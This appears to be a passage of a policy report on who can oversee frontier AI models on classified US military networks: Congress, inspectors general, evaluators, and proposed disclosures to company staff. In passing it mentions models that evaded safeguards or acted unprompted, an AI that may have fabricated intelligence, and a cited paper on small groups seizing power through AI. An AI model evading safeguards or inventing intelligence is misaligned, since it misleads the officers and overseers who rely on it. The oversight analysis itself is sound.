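| German committee | Matters within the staff council's rights, unless the department withholds them | Members come from an elected council but need government clearance | Can refuse consent on some workplace matters | None on classified matters |
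| British Staff Counsellor | All relevant documents | Outside the agencies; appointed by the prime minister | None; can recommend | None; reports to ministers are secret |
| Cleared representatives at atomic plants | Facts needed for bargaining | Chosen by workers, but the government could reject their union | Limited by no-strike pledges | Could report only unclassified facts |
| Cleared company directors | Facts needed for a classified contract | Answer to the company and its shareholders | Can vote to refuse or end a contract, within its terms | None |
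| Excluded company directors | None | Answer to the company and its shareholders | Can vote on the business without knowing classified facts | None |
| Proxy holders | Facts needed for a classified contract | Independent of the foreign owner; approved by the government | Run the company and can refuse work | None |
| Government security committee | Facts needed to protect classified information | Cleared members of the company's board | Can stop practices that endanger secrets | None; the company reports to the government |
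| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No current access publicly confirmed | Part of the controlling nonprofit | Can halt a model release; unclear for government versions | None published |
| Anthropic's board | Amodei has a clearance; others unconfirmed | Includes the chief executive | Can refuse or end a contract, within its terms | None published |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No access publicly confirmed | Trustees have no financial stake | Only indirectly, by electing directors | None published |

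An AI company could combine the better features of these arrangements. Its employees could elect several candidates, and the company could ask the Pentagon to clear one or two of them to review misuse of the model. The contract would have to make that review part of the work, so that the representatives had a need-to-know. It could also give them the same access to relevant documents as the Staff Counsellor and let them report directly to a board committee that can halt a release.

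The Pentagon might refuse such a clause, and it could reject any candidate with little explanation. An office with many non-citizens, such as Google DeepMind's in London, would also have few candidates. Even an elected representative whom the Pentagon had accepted could not tell staff about a classified misuse. Staff would need to agree with her beforehand on what she would do if the company ignored her, such as resigning from the role, because she might not be free to explain her actions afterward.

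## Congress, inspectors general and outside evaluators

A cleared representative inside a company sees only what the Pentagon lets her see. Congress has more leverage because it funds the military and writes the laws that govern it, and some of its committees receive classified reports. One argument against telling engineers what a military command asks a model is that elected representatives already watch on the engineers' behalf. Outsiders can't fully check this because the committees hear most of their evidence in secret, but several senior members of Congress complained in 2026 that they had learned very little about military AI.

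### What each public body can see and demand

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information by virtue of their office, so they don't need clearances, but their staff do. In practice, a member's committee seats largely determine which secrets she hears.

| Body | What it may see | What it can compel | Published findings on frontier AI on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services committees | Classified Pentagon programs | Documents and testimony, by subpoena; can also write conditions into the defense bill | None known |
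| Intelligence committees | Intelligence activities of all agencies | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | None known |
| An individual senator | What her committees receive | Nothing on her own | None |
| Pentagon inspector general | Pentagon records, unless the defense secretary stops the inquiry | Documents and testimony from contractors | None known |
| Intelligence community inspector general | Agency records, unless the director of national intelligence stops the inquiry | Documents from contractors | None known |
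| Government Accountability Office | Agency records, with exceptions for intelligence | Agency records, if necessary through a lawsuit | None known |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Agency records; needs the attorney general to subpoena outsiders | None known |

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and agencies must provide any material the committees request. The act doesn't specify when a new analysis tool is important enough to report. An agency could describe an operation accurately without mentioning that a model had selected which phone numbers to follow.

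Section 119 of title 10 requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year on the Pentagon's special access programs, which limit knowledge to a smaller group than the classification level alone would. The report goes to the armed services and appropriations committees and gives a short description, the main milestones and the cost of each program. The Pentagon can't start a new program until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days. The secretary can leave out information he decides is too sensitive for the report, but he must then give it, with his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

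A model on an ordinary Secret network isn't a special access program, so section 119 doesn't require a report on it. If officers use a model inside such a program, the committees should learn that the program exists and what it costs. But the required description is brief and need not cover the software, so committee members would have to know enough to ask about the model.

A committee that gets no answer can issue a subpoena, but the executive branch may resist and the courts are slow. Congress can also put pressure on officials directly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

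### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. In March 2026 she asked the Pentagon for the full text of its agreement with xAI and requested an unclassified reply by 27 March, according to Sowa's *Senatorka ostrzega przed narzędziem Muska*, which draws on an NBC News report. On 23 March, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again, this time about his treatment of Anthropic and the demand that suppliers accept any lawful use.

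Warren wrote a third time on 6 July, after the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies. She complained that despite earlier requests the Pentagon had "provided no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond the standard of lawful operational use. She added that the announcement's only evidence of success was the volume of use, with more than 1.3 million employees writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. These counts do not show what the prompts were for.

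Warren asked ten questions and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. She wanted the full contract language for each company, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of choosing targets and how it checked the results, whether it ran AI on bulk data about Americans, including data it had bought, and how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models for the same task.

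These are close to the questions a worried employee would ask, and the Pentagon could probably answer most of those about contract terms without revealing classified information. No reply from the Pentagon is public, but it may have answered privately or briefed the committee in a closed session.

On the same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to seven of the eight companies, leaving out OpenAI, which she had already questioned in March. She urged each of the seven to release its full contract, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026).

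Warren could not legally force anyone to answer. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members of Congress, including the senior minority members of committees, can't conduct oversight on Congress's behalf unless their chamber or committee authorizes them. The executive branch can treat their letters as requests. If the armed services committee had voted to subpoena the contracts, Hegseth would have been legally required to respond, even if he disputed the extent of that duty. Republicans controlled the committee, and no such subpoena is publicly known.

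Two months after her letter, The Intercept published an account of the contract records it had obtained by suing the Pentagon. As far as the public record shows, the lawsuit yielded more information from the Pentagon than the senator's letter did, even though she sits on the committee that oversees it.

Other senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, went to the companies first. In March they wrote to suppliers that had agreed to any lawful use of their products and asked for answers by 3 April. They asked what responsibility a company would have to notify Congress if the Pentagon used its product unlawfully (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A duty to notify would give Congress a source of information besides the Pentagon, but OpenAI's published contract language doesn't include one.

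### Inspectors general and two reported AI failures

Warner returned to the subject in September with Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine two incidents, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In one, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. In the other, the military called off an interception after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that an AI model may have made up.

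The senators based their letter on press reports, and Gulf News cautions that the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure. In a later letter about President Trump's own use of chatbots, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia described a strike on an elementary school that killed 123 children and a near-miss that could have started a war with China. These appear to be the same incidents the senators wrote about. Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November (FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

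An inspector general is well placed to investigate such incidents. She can read the government's own records, so she wouldn't depend on a supplier's. She could presumably obtain the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded and that Anthropic can't read. She could also interview the officers who acted on a model's answer and find out whether any of them had checked the map.

The Pentagon's inspector general reports to the defense secretary, whose department she investigates. The secretary may stop an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, and both could apply to a targeting model in wartime. The inspector general must then inform congressional committees within 30 days. The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general and must explain its use to the intelligence committees within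 seven days. In either case, some members of Congress would at least learn that an investigation had been blocked. These powers make the senators' request for "unrestricted" access understandable.

The president can also fire an inspector general who displeases him. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. That may make Storch's successors slower to open inquiries that the defense secretary would dislike.

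The House intelligence committee has approved a bill that would give the intelligence community's inspector general more law enforcement powers to address fraud, waste and mismanagement. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the bill would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, in response to a recent case. The ban suggests that agencies do not reliably keep lawmakers informed. The bill would also increase spending on access to frontier models.

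### The Government Accountability Office and the privacy board

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, mostly when a committee asks or a law requires it. It has auditors with security clearances and can sue an agency that withholds records, except records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have also long resisted its audits of their core work. GAO is therefore more likely to be able to answer a question about an Army command than one about the National Security Agency.

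GAO has examined how the Pentagon plans and buys AI. In 2022 it reported that the department had counted at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified ones. A congressional committee could ask GAO to review the classified projects too, for example to check whether commanders test a model before they rely on it. When GAO writes a classified report, it often also publishes an unclassified version, which company employees could read.

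The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board seems well suited to examine surveillance that uses AI, because its members can review classified data. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct business. After Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) still described her as the sole member in April 2026. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were illegal (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The two former members were still fighting the case in November 2026, when their lawyer argued before the D.C. Circuit that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress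 Blocked Firing By Trump*).

The board's staff can still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 the staff issued a report that largely praised Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report." He was questioning its independence, which is a fair concern when one member leads a board that Congress designed for five.

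Even a full board could examine only some classified uses of AI. PolicyRisk's *§2000ee Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* summarizes the board's mandate as reviewing what the executive branch does to fight terrorism. The board could review the use of a model to search Americans' messages for links to a terrorist group, but probably not the use of one to select targets in Iran.

The intelligence agencies published their annual surveillance figures on the same day as the staff report. FBI searches for Americans' information in the Section 702 data rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. Officials can evidently publish a count of searches in a classified database, but they publish no comparable count of the questions analysts ask AI models about Americans.

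### Presidential rules and the defense bills

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, and a framework issued with it, would have given these bodies rules and records to check agencies' use of AI against. The framework banned some uses, including unlawfully suppressing free speech and removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required national security agencies to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. The public had no right to see the inventories, but a congressional committee or inspector general could ask for them by name.

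The Trump administration revoked the memorandum, and Warner, Reed and Coons criticized the revocation in their September letter. Part of Trump's June memorandum is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies must still keep such an inventory.

Congress requires some reports in the annual defense authorization acts, mainly about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees when it changes its directive on these weapons, and the act for 2025 added yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous systems. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to give notice when officials waive parts of the directive and to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. These duties help with one of the red lines. However, a model that drafts target lists for human officers isn't an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could use it every day without triggering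 any of the reports on such weapons.

The House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a program to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development to operation (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The program is the most useful of the pending proposals because investigators could ask for the incident record instead of relying on newspapers. The Senate failed to begin debate on its own bill in July, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain in mid-November.

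A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million to report to the Pentagon. They would have to disclose who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and describe past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of model weights, and would have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

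Gillibrand presents the bill as a guardrail on a Pentagon that is adopting powerful AI too quickly. Banks told Vincent that it would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats," and the bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is closer to his description. The bill would give the Pentagon much more information about the companies and their staff, but give the companies none about the Pentagon. If an engineer kept asking questions about a classified project, her employer might then have a reason to record her name.

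### Who tests a model and who watches its use

Government and private evaluators can examine a model without seeing anything a customer does with it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with AI companies under which federal experts test their models, in some cases in classified settings. Secrecy is useful for this work because testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires asking questions that are themselves secret. But company researchers without security clearances may be unable to read the results for a model they built.

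These tests mainly concern what a model can do. If the center tested a government version and the public one, it could also measure how much their refusals differ. It doesn't monitor what officers later type, and the agreements give it no role in deciding whether a particular military use is acceptable.

The White House has also announced that the government will vet new AI models, according to *Ограничения коммерческого ИИ замедлили военные разработки в США* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews that relays a New York Times report. The vetting doesn't cover open models, which the military could download and run on a closed network without the supplier knowing. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported in August that officials and companies were also preparing safety measures they hadn't made public, and that lawmakers had attacked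 the strategy as "ad-hoc."

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much more than those who get a finished model for a week. They might read training plans, watch safety tests as they happen and talk to the staff who ran them. At Anthropic they still couldn't watch military use, because the company itself can't, and at OpenAI they would need a clearance and a need-to-know to read any logs. Both promises arose from a debate about how fast companies should develop frontier models, and neither company has said its evaluators will cover classified work.

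In the White House accord of 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, but doesn't test the model or examine how it is used. Such an audit could still help with classified contracts. The auditor could ask whether OpenAI has a written procedure for a classifier alarm on a Pentagon network, and whether a cleared person is responsible for it, without learning what set off any alarm. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which also supply the classified networks, weren't among the six.

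### Whether Congress can stand in for employees

The democratic argument for leaving oversight to Congress is strong. Voters can remove a senator but not a research scientist, who may be a citizen of another country and who answers to a private employer. Congress can also outlaw a use of AI it dislikes, whereas a company policy can't bind the military as a law does, and a new chief executive can drop it overnight.

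Congress has seldom used that power on military AI. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as "far from passing" guardrails. Members would need to know how the military uses models to write a good law about it, and Warren's account suggests that many didn't know. Reed and Warner would normally be among the first to hear of a sensitive program, yet they cited press reports when they asked for an investigation of the Minab strike.

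Most of this evidence comes from Democrats who were in the minority and had political reasons to accuse the administration of secrecy. Members can't quote a classified briefing in a public letter, so Reed and Warner may have known more than they wrote. But the Republican-led House also wanted a new program to track AI incidents, which suggests that the Pentagon had no adequate record of them. If so, it couldn't have given Congress a full account even in a closed session.

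Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's oversight plans include federal agencies' use of AI-powered surveillance tools. Committee chairs who were refused contracts as minority members will be able to seek subpoenas for them. They could also ask GAO to audit a classified deployment or call the inspectors general to testify.

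Even well-informed committees would answer a different question from the one employees ask. Senators want to know whether a use is lawful and wise, while an engineer at OpenAI may want to know whether her company has kept its promise about surveillance. A senator who supports the surveillance has little reason to care about that promise. Committees also have no duty to report to company staff, and their public findings can come too late for an employee who has to decide this year whether to keep working on a model. The Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation program in 2009 but didn't publish a summary of its findings until December 2014, after a long dispute over what it could declassify.

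## What uncleared employees could still be told

People who know a secret can sometimes share a judgment based on it without sharing the secret. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier that detects conversations about making such weapons. People who know how the weapons work advised them.

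### The nuclear-risk classifier

An AI company can't easily judge by itself which questions about nuclear physics are dangerous, because much of the knowledge is secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a legitimate researcher and someone trying to build a bomb may ask similar questions. NNSA staff therefore spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

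According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team." Anthropic didn't name the level or say whether the team's members had clearances. But the list was probably unclassified, because Anthropic trained the classifier on it and ran the classifier on ordinary Claude traffic, which would have been hard to do with classified indicators. The list still drew on the judgment of people with access to secrets.

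NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts based on examples from NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

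In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful and only about 80 harmless. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 30 would still have about a 7 percent chance of getting all 80 right.

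The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations at once, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic published no detection or error rates for real traffic.

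Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater." AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* summarizes her argument that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Even if she is right about the safety benefit, the two organizations found a workable way to share a judgment without revealing the secrets behind it.

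NNSA also had a reason to help because it wanted Anthropic to catch would-be bomb makers. A Pentagon office would gain much less from sharing a judgment about its own use of a model, and may embarrass itself. The method could work for military contracts, but the company would probably have to negotiate for it.

### Proposals for telling staff more

The most detailed proposal comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organization Forethought published in April 2025. The paper is about how a small group could seize power if it alone controlled the most capable AI systems. It recommends that AI developers disclose who uses their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, so that more people can notice illegitimate use.

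For military systems, the paper recommends giving this information to trusted outsiders and publishing a redacted version. If full publication would endanger national security, the information should still go to "a significant number of employees," as well as government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Independent auditors would check that the shared information was accurate and the redactions were appropriate.

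The proposal doesn't explain how those employees would meet the need-to-know rule. They could meet it only if the contract made watching for abuse part of their work. The paper does favor contracts as a way for companies and governments to share power, on the grounds that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Since the paper was written, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic has shown how hard the Pentagon can push a supplier to change those terms.

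Companies already use a simpler method for their own secrets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has a fuller internal version and a public version that redacts proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. The report covers safeguards against misuse of Anthropic's models, not government contracts, but a company could similarly write an internal and a public description of a model version made for government. The internal description would give staff more detail than the public gets, and neither would contain anything classified.

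Some employees have asked for help interpreting contracts. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyze the surveillance language that Altman announced in March 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). A lawyer could read all the unclassified terms and tell staff whether those terms support the company's red lines.

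Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) describes a letter from Google employees who wanted the company to refuse all classified work. They also asked to see existing contracts, and that access would help staff at a company that has accepted classified work too.

### Telling staff and telling the public

Many Pentagon contracts contain a standard clause from the department's procurement rules, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016). It forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract to "anyone outside the Contractor's organization" without written approval. It exempts information that is already public and some fundamental research. Employees are inside the organization, so the clause does not stop management from sharing unclassified information about the contract with them.

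The clause doesn't define "organization," so management should ask before it briefs staff at a foreign subsidiary. A subcontractor must send its requests for approval through the main contractor. Agreements outside the normal procurement rules may be worded differently, so a company has to check its own.

The rules for classified contracts likewise require a review before a contractor publicly releases any unclassified information about the contract. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, a company can normally disclose without approval that it has received a contract, what the contract is for in general terms, whether it will need to hire or dismiss people, and usually the contract's total value. The contracting agency can prohibit any of these disclosures, and it can authorize others in "a specific agreement with the contractor."

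A company could use such an agreement to settle in advance what it will tell people and when. It would be wise to seek approval for public release even if management only meant to inform employees, because a message to several thousand people may well leak. The standard clause requires the company to request approval at least ten business days before the release.

### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below is original to this report, and no company or agency has adopted it. It covers facts about oversight and about how a company built and supplied a model. It leaves out individual military uses, which the government is most likely to classify.

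| Item | What staff would receive | Who could lawfully release it | What might block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training changes | A list of changes the company made to each government version before delivery | Company management | Classified training data; a change that the contract lists as classified; trade secrets |
| Refusal policy | Refusal rates of the public and government versions on the same unclassified prompts | Company management | An agency's decision that the rates reveal a weakness in a military system |
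| Policy exceptions | Uses allowed to government customers but forbidden to others | Company management; the agency must approve details of a secret customer or mission | An exception so specific that it reveals the mission |
| Contract limits | Clauses on permitted uses, monitoring and suspension of service | Company management for its own staff; the contracting officer must approve release to outsiders | A classified annex; restrictions on controlled unclassified information; confidentiality terms |
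| Number of cleared staff | A range for the whole company, and another for those who can read usage logs | Company management; the agency should approve figures for a single project | A number that reveals the size of a secret project |
| Referrals by a stand-in body | A yearly range for matters sent to the board, the agency or an inspector general | The contracting agency, by approving the format beforehand and each figure before release | Classified details; an open investigation; a figure that points to one event |

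Management can check most of these items against the contract's security specification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* requires that document to identify the specific classified elements of the work. If an agency classifies something the company thinks is harmless, the company can ask the agency to reconsider and then challenge the decision in writing. If the company gets no answer within 60 days, it can seek help from the government's industrial security authority, and if it gets none within 120 days, it can appeal to an interagency panel. The government may not penalize a company for challenging a classification.

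Employees would learn more from refusal rates than from a general promise that a model is safe. Suppose the public model refuses 40 of 100 test prompts about cyberattacks and the government version refuses 5. An employee would know how much the two differ without learning whether any officer had asked for a cyberattack. Management would have to say when the tests were run, because an agency may customize the model after delivery.

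The government has released this kind of information inconsistently. It gave The Intercept the disputed phrase about "minimal refusal rates" but blacked out the later text on mission models. The California court's order in the Anthropic case describes several policy exceptions, so a general description of one need not endanger a mission.

Contract limits also need a date, so that staff know which version of government policy applies. If a contract forbids only what current policy forbids, a new policy can loosen the limit without any change to the contract. In June 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

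The rules suggest that a company should be cautious about disclosing how many of its staff are cleared. It may not freely disclose a contract's value if that would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area, and a headcount can reveal the same thing. The company could instead give a range such as "20 to 50 people", which would still let employees know whether a handful of people or a whole department does classified work.

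Referrals are the hardest item to release because they come closest to revealing actual use. Publishing a count of one a month after a controversial strike would invite people to connect the two. A yearly range would reduce that risk, but it would come too late to help an employee who wanted to object to the strike.

### What a "no concern" statement is worth

A company might also ask a cleared representative, such as one elected by staff and accepted by the Pentagon, to review how the military uses its model. Suppose she tells her colleagues every quarter, in words the Pentagon has approved, that she has "no concern" about a breach of the company's red lines. The more likely she is to notice a breach, the more this should reassure them.

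Assume for illustration that there is a 10 percent chance of a breach in any quarter. Assume also that she never raises a false alarm, so she always makes the statement when there has been no breach. If she would notice half of all breaches, she also makes it in half of the quarters with a breach. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that there was a breach even though she said "no concern":

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3 percent

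In 1,000 such quarters, 100 would have a breach and she would miss 50 of them. She would say "no concern" in those 50 and in the 900 quarters without a breach, so 50 of her 950 statements would be wrong.

If she would notice only a tenth of breaches, she misses 90 percent of them:

(0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 9.1 percent

Her colleagues initially put the chance of a breach at 10 percent, so they have learned almost nothing from the statement. To bring the chance down to 1 percent, she would have to notice about 91 percent of breaches. She may be equally honest and careful in all three cases, but how informative the statement is depends on her access.

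Repeating the statement helps little if she misses a breach for the same reason each time. If a breach continues all year and she has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it each quarter, four statements would reduce the chance of a breach to about 0.7 percent. But if she can't see the network where it happens, she will miss it every quarter, and the chance stays at 5.3 percent after the fourth statement.

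She should therefore describe her access along with her conclusion, as far as the agency allows. She could report, for example, that she read a random sample of 500 flagged conversations on the Secret network and had no access to the Top Secret one. The company and the Pentagon could also measure what share of breaches she notices by placing invented ones among the records she reviews, much as Anthropic and NNSA tested their classifier on invented conversations. If she found 12 out of 20, staff would have a rough detection rate.

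### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

The government could object that an adversary can combine disclosures that are harmless individually. Suppose a company's cleared staff double in March, the new government version of its model stops refusing requests to analyze ship movements, and its policy gains an exception for an unnamed naval customer. Each fact may be unclassified, but together they suggest that the navy is preparing something.

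The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the connection it reveals itself meets the standards for classification. An agency can't properly withhold information just because someone might combine it with something else.

The company can reduce the danger by releasing all its disclosures once a year on a fixed date, so that the timing reveals nothing. The agency would review each release together with earlier ones. If the combination revealed too much, the company could widen a range or describe an exception more generally. This would make the disclosures less useful, particularly those about staff numbers and referrals. The objection applies much less to disclosing contract limits, because a clause that forbids mass surveillance doesn't reveal any operation.

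### When the statement doesn't come

If a representative says "no concern" every quarter and then stops, her colleagues can infer that something may be wrong. In the example above, where she never raises a false alarm, a missing statement raises the probability of a breach from 10 to 100 percent, so her colleagues learn far more from her silence than from her statements. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse such an arrangement, and a representative who used her silence as a signal might be accused of disclosing classified information.

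The company could make her silence ambiguous by canceling one statement in ten at random, whatever she has found. With a 50 percent detection rate, 145 of 1,000 quarters would pass without a statement, and 55 of those would involve a breach. The chance of a breach would be about 38 percent when a statement was missing and still 5.3 percent when she reported "no concern." But 38 percent may be more than the Pentagon will accept, and missing statements would alarm the staff in many quarters when there had been no breach.

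A safer arrangement would drop the verdict and have the representative report every quarter on her access, whatever she finds. She would tell colleagues whether the review took place, which records she could read and whether anyone had refused her requests, as far as the agency allowed. Referrals would appear only in the yearly range. Staff would lose the early warning, but they would know whether anyone could have noticed a breach. The agreement should also forbid the Pentagon from making her say "no concern" when she has one, because the statement would otherwise be worthless.

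### Spies among the staff

A foreign government may have agents at an AI company, so anything management tells all employees could reach that government. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum directed agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. An adversary could use a list of cleared employees to choose whom to bribe or threaten. It would also value examples of prompts that get past the safeguards on a government version of a model.

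The schedule should therefore contain only facts that would do little damage if a foreign intelligence service obtained them. It gives refusal rates for broad categories without the prompts, and the number of cleared staff without their names. Even broad refusal rates might help an adversary guess where a military system is weak, so the agency could have good reason to withhold some of them.

A spy on the technical staff would want the model's weights or training methods, and some engineers need access to those for their ordinary work. Companies therefore have good reason to control that access tightly. Keeping employees from knowing which uses a contract allows would do much less to stop espionage, so the risk of spies is a poor reason for it.

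### Suppliers that ask for less

The Pentagon can also choose a company that asks for fewer disclosures, and the designation of Anthropic shows that a supplier can lose far more than one contract in a dispute over terms.

This is a serious obstacle to a cleared representative or a count of referrals, because both need the Pentagon's cooperation. A company would have little power to insist on them if its rivals did not. Companies would be in a stronger position if Congress required the same clause in every contract, since the Pentagon would then gain nothing by choosing the least demanding supplier.

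Management can usually tell its own staff about training changes, refusal rates, policy exceptions and contract limits without asking the Pentagon for anything new. Secrecy about them can also hurt a company that competes for researchers, so it has its own reasons to show them the terms before a customer starts using the model. After OpenAI announced its classified agreement, one employee told Gold that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon.
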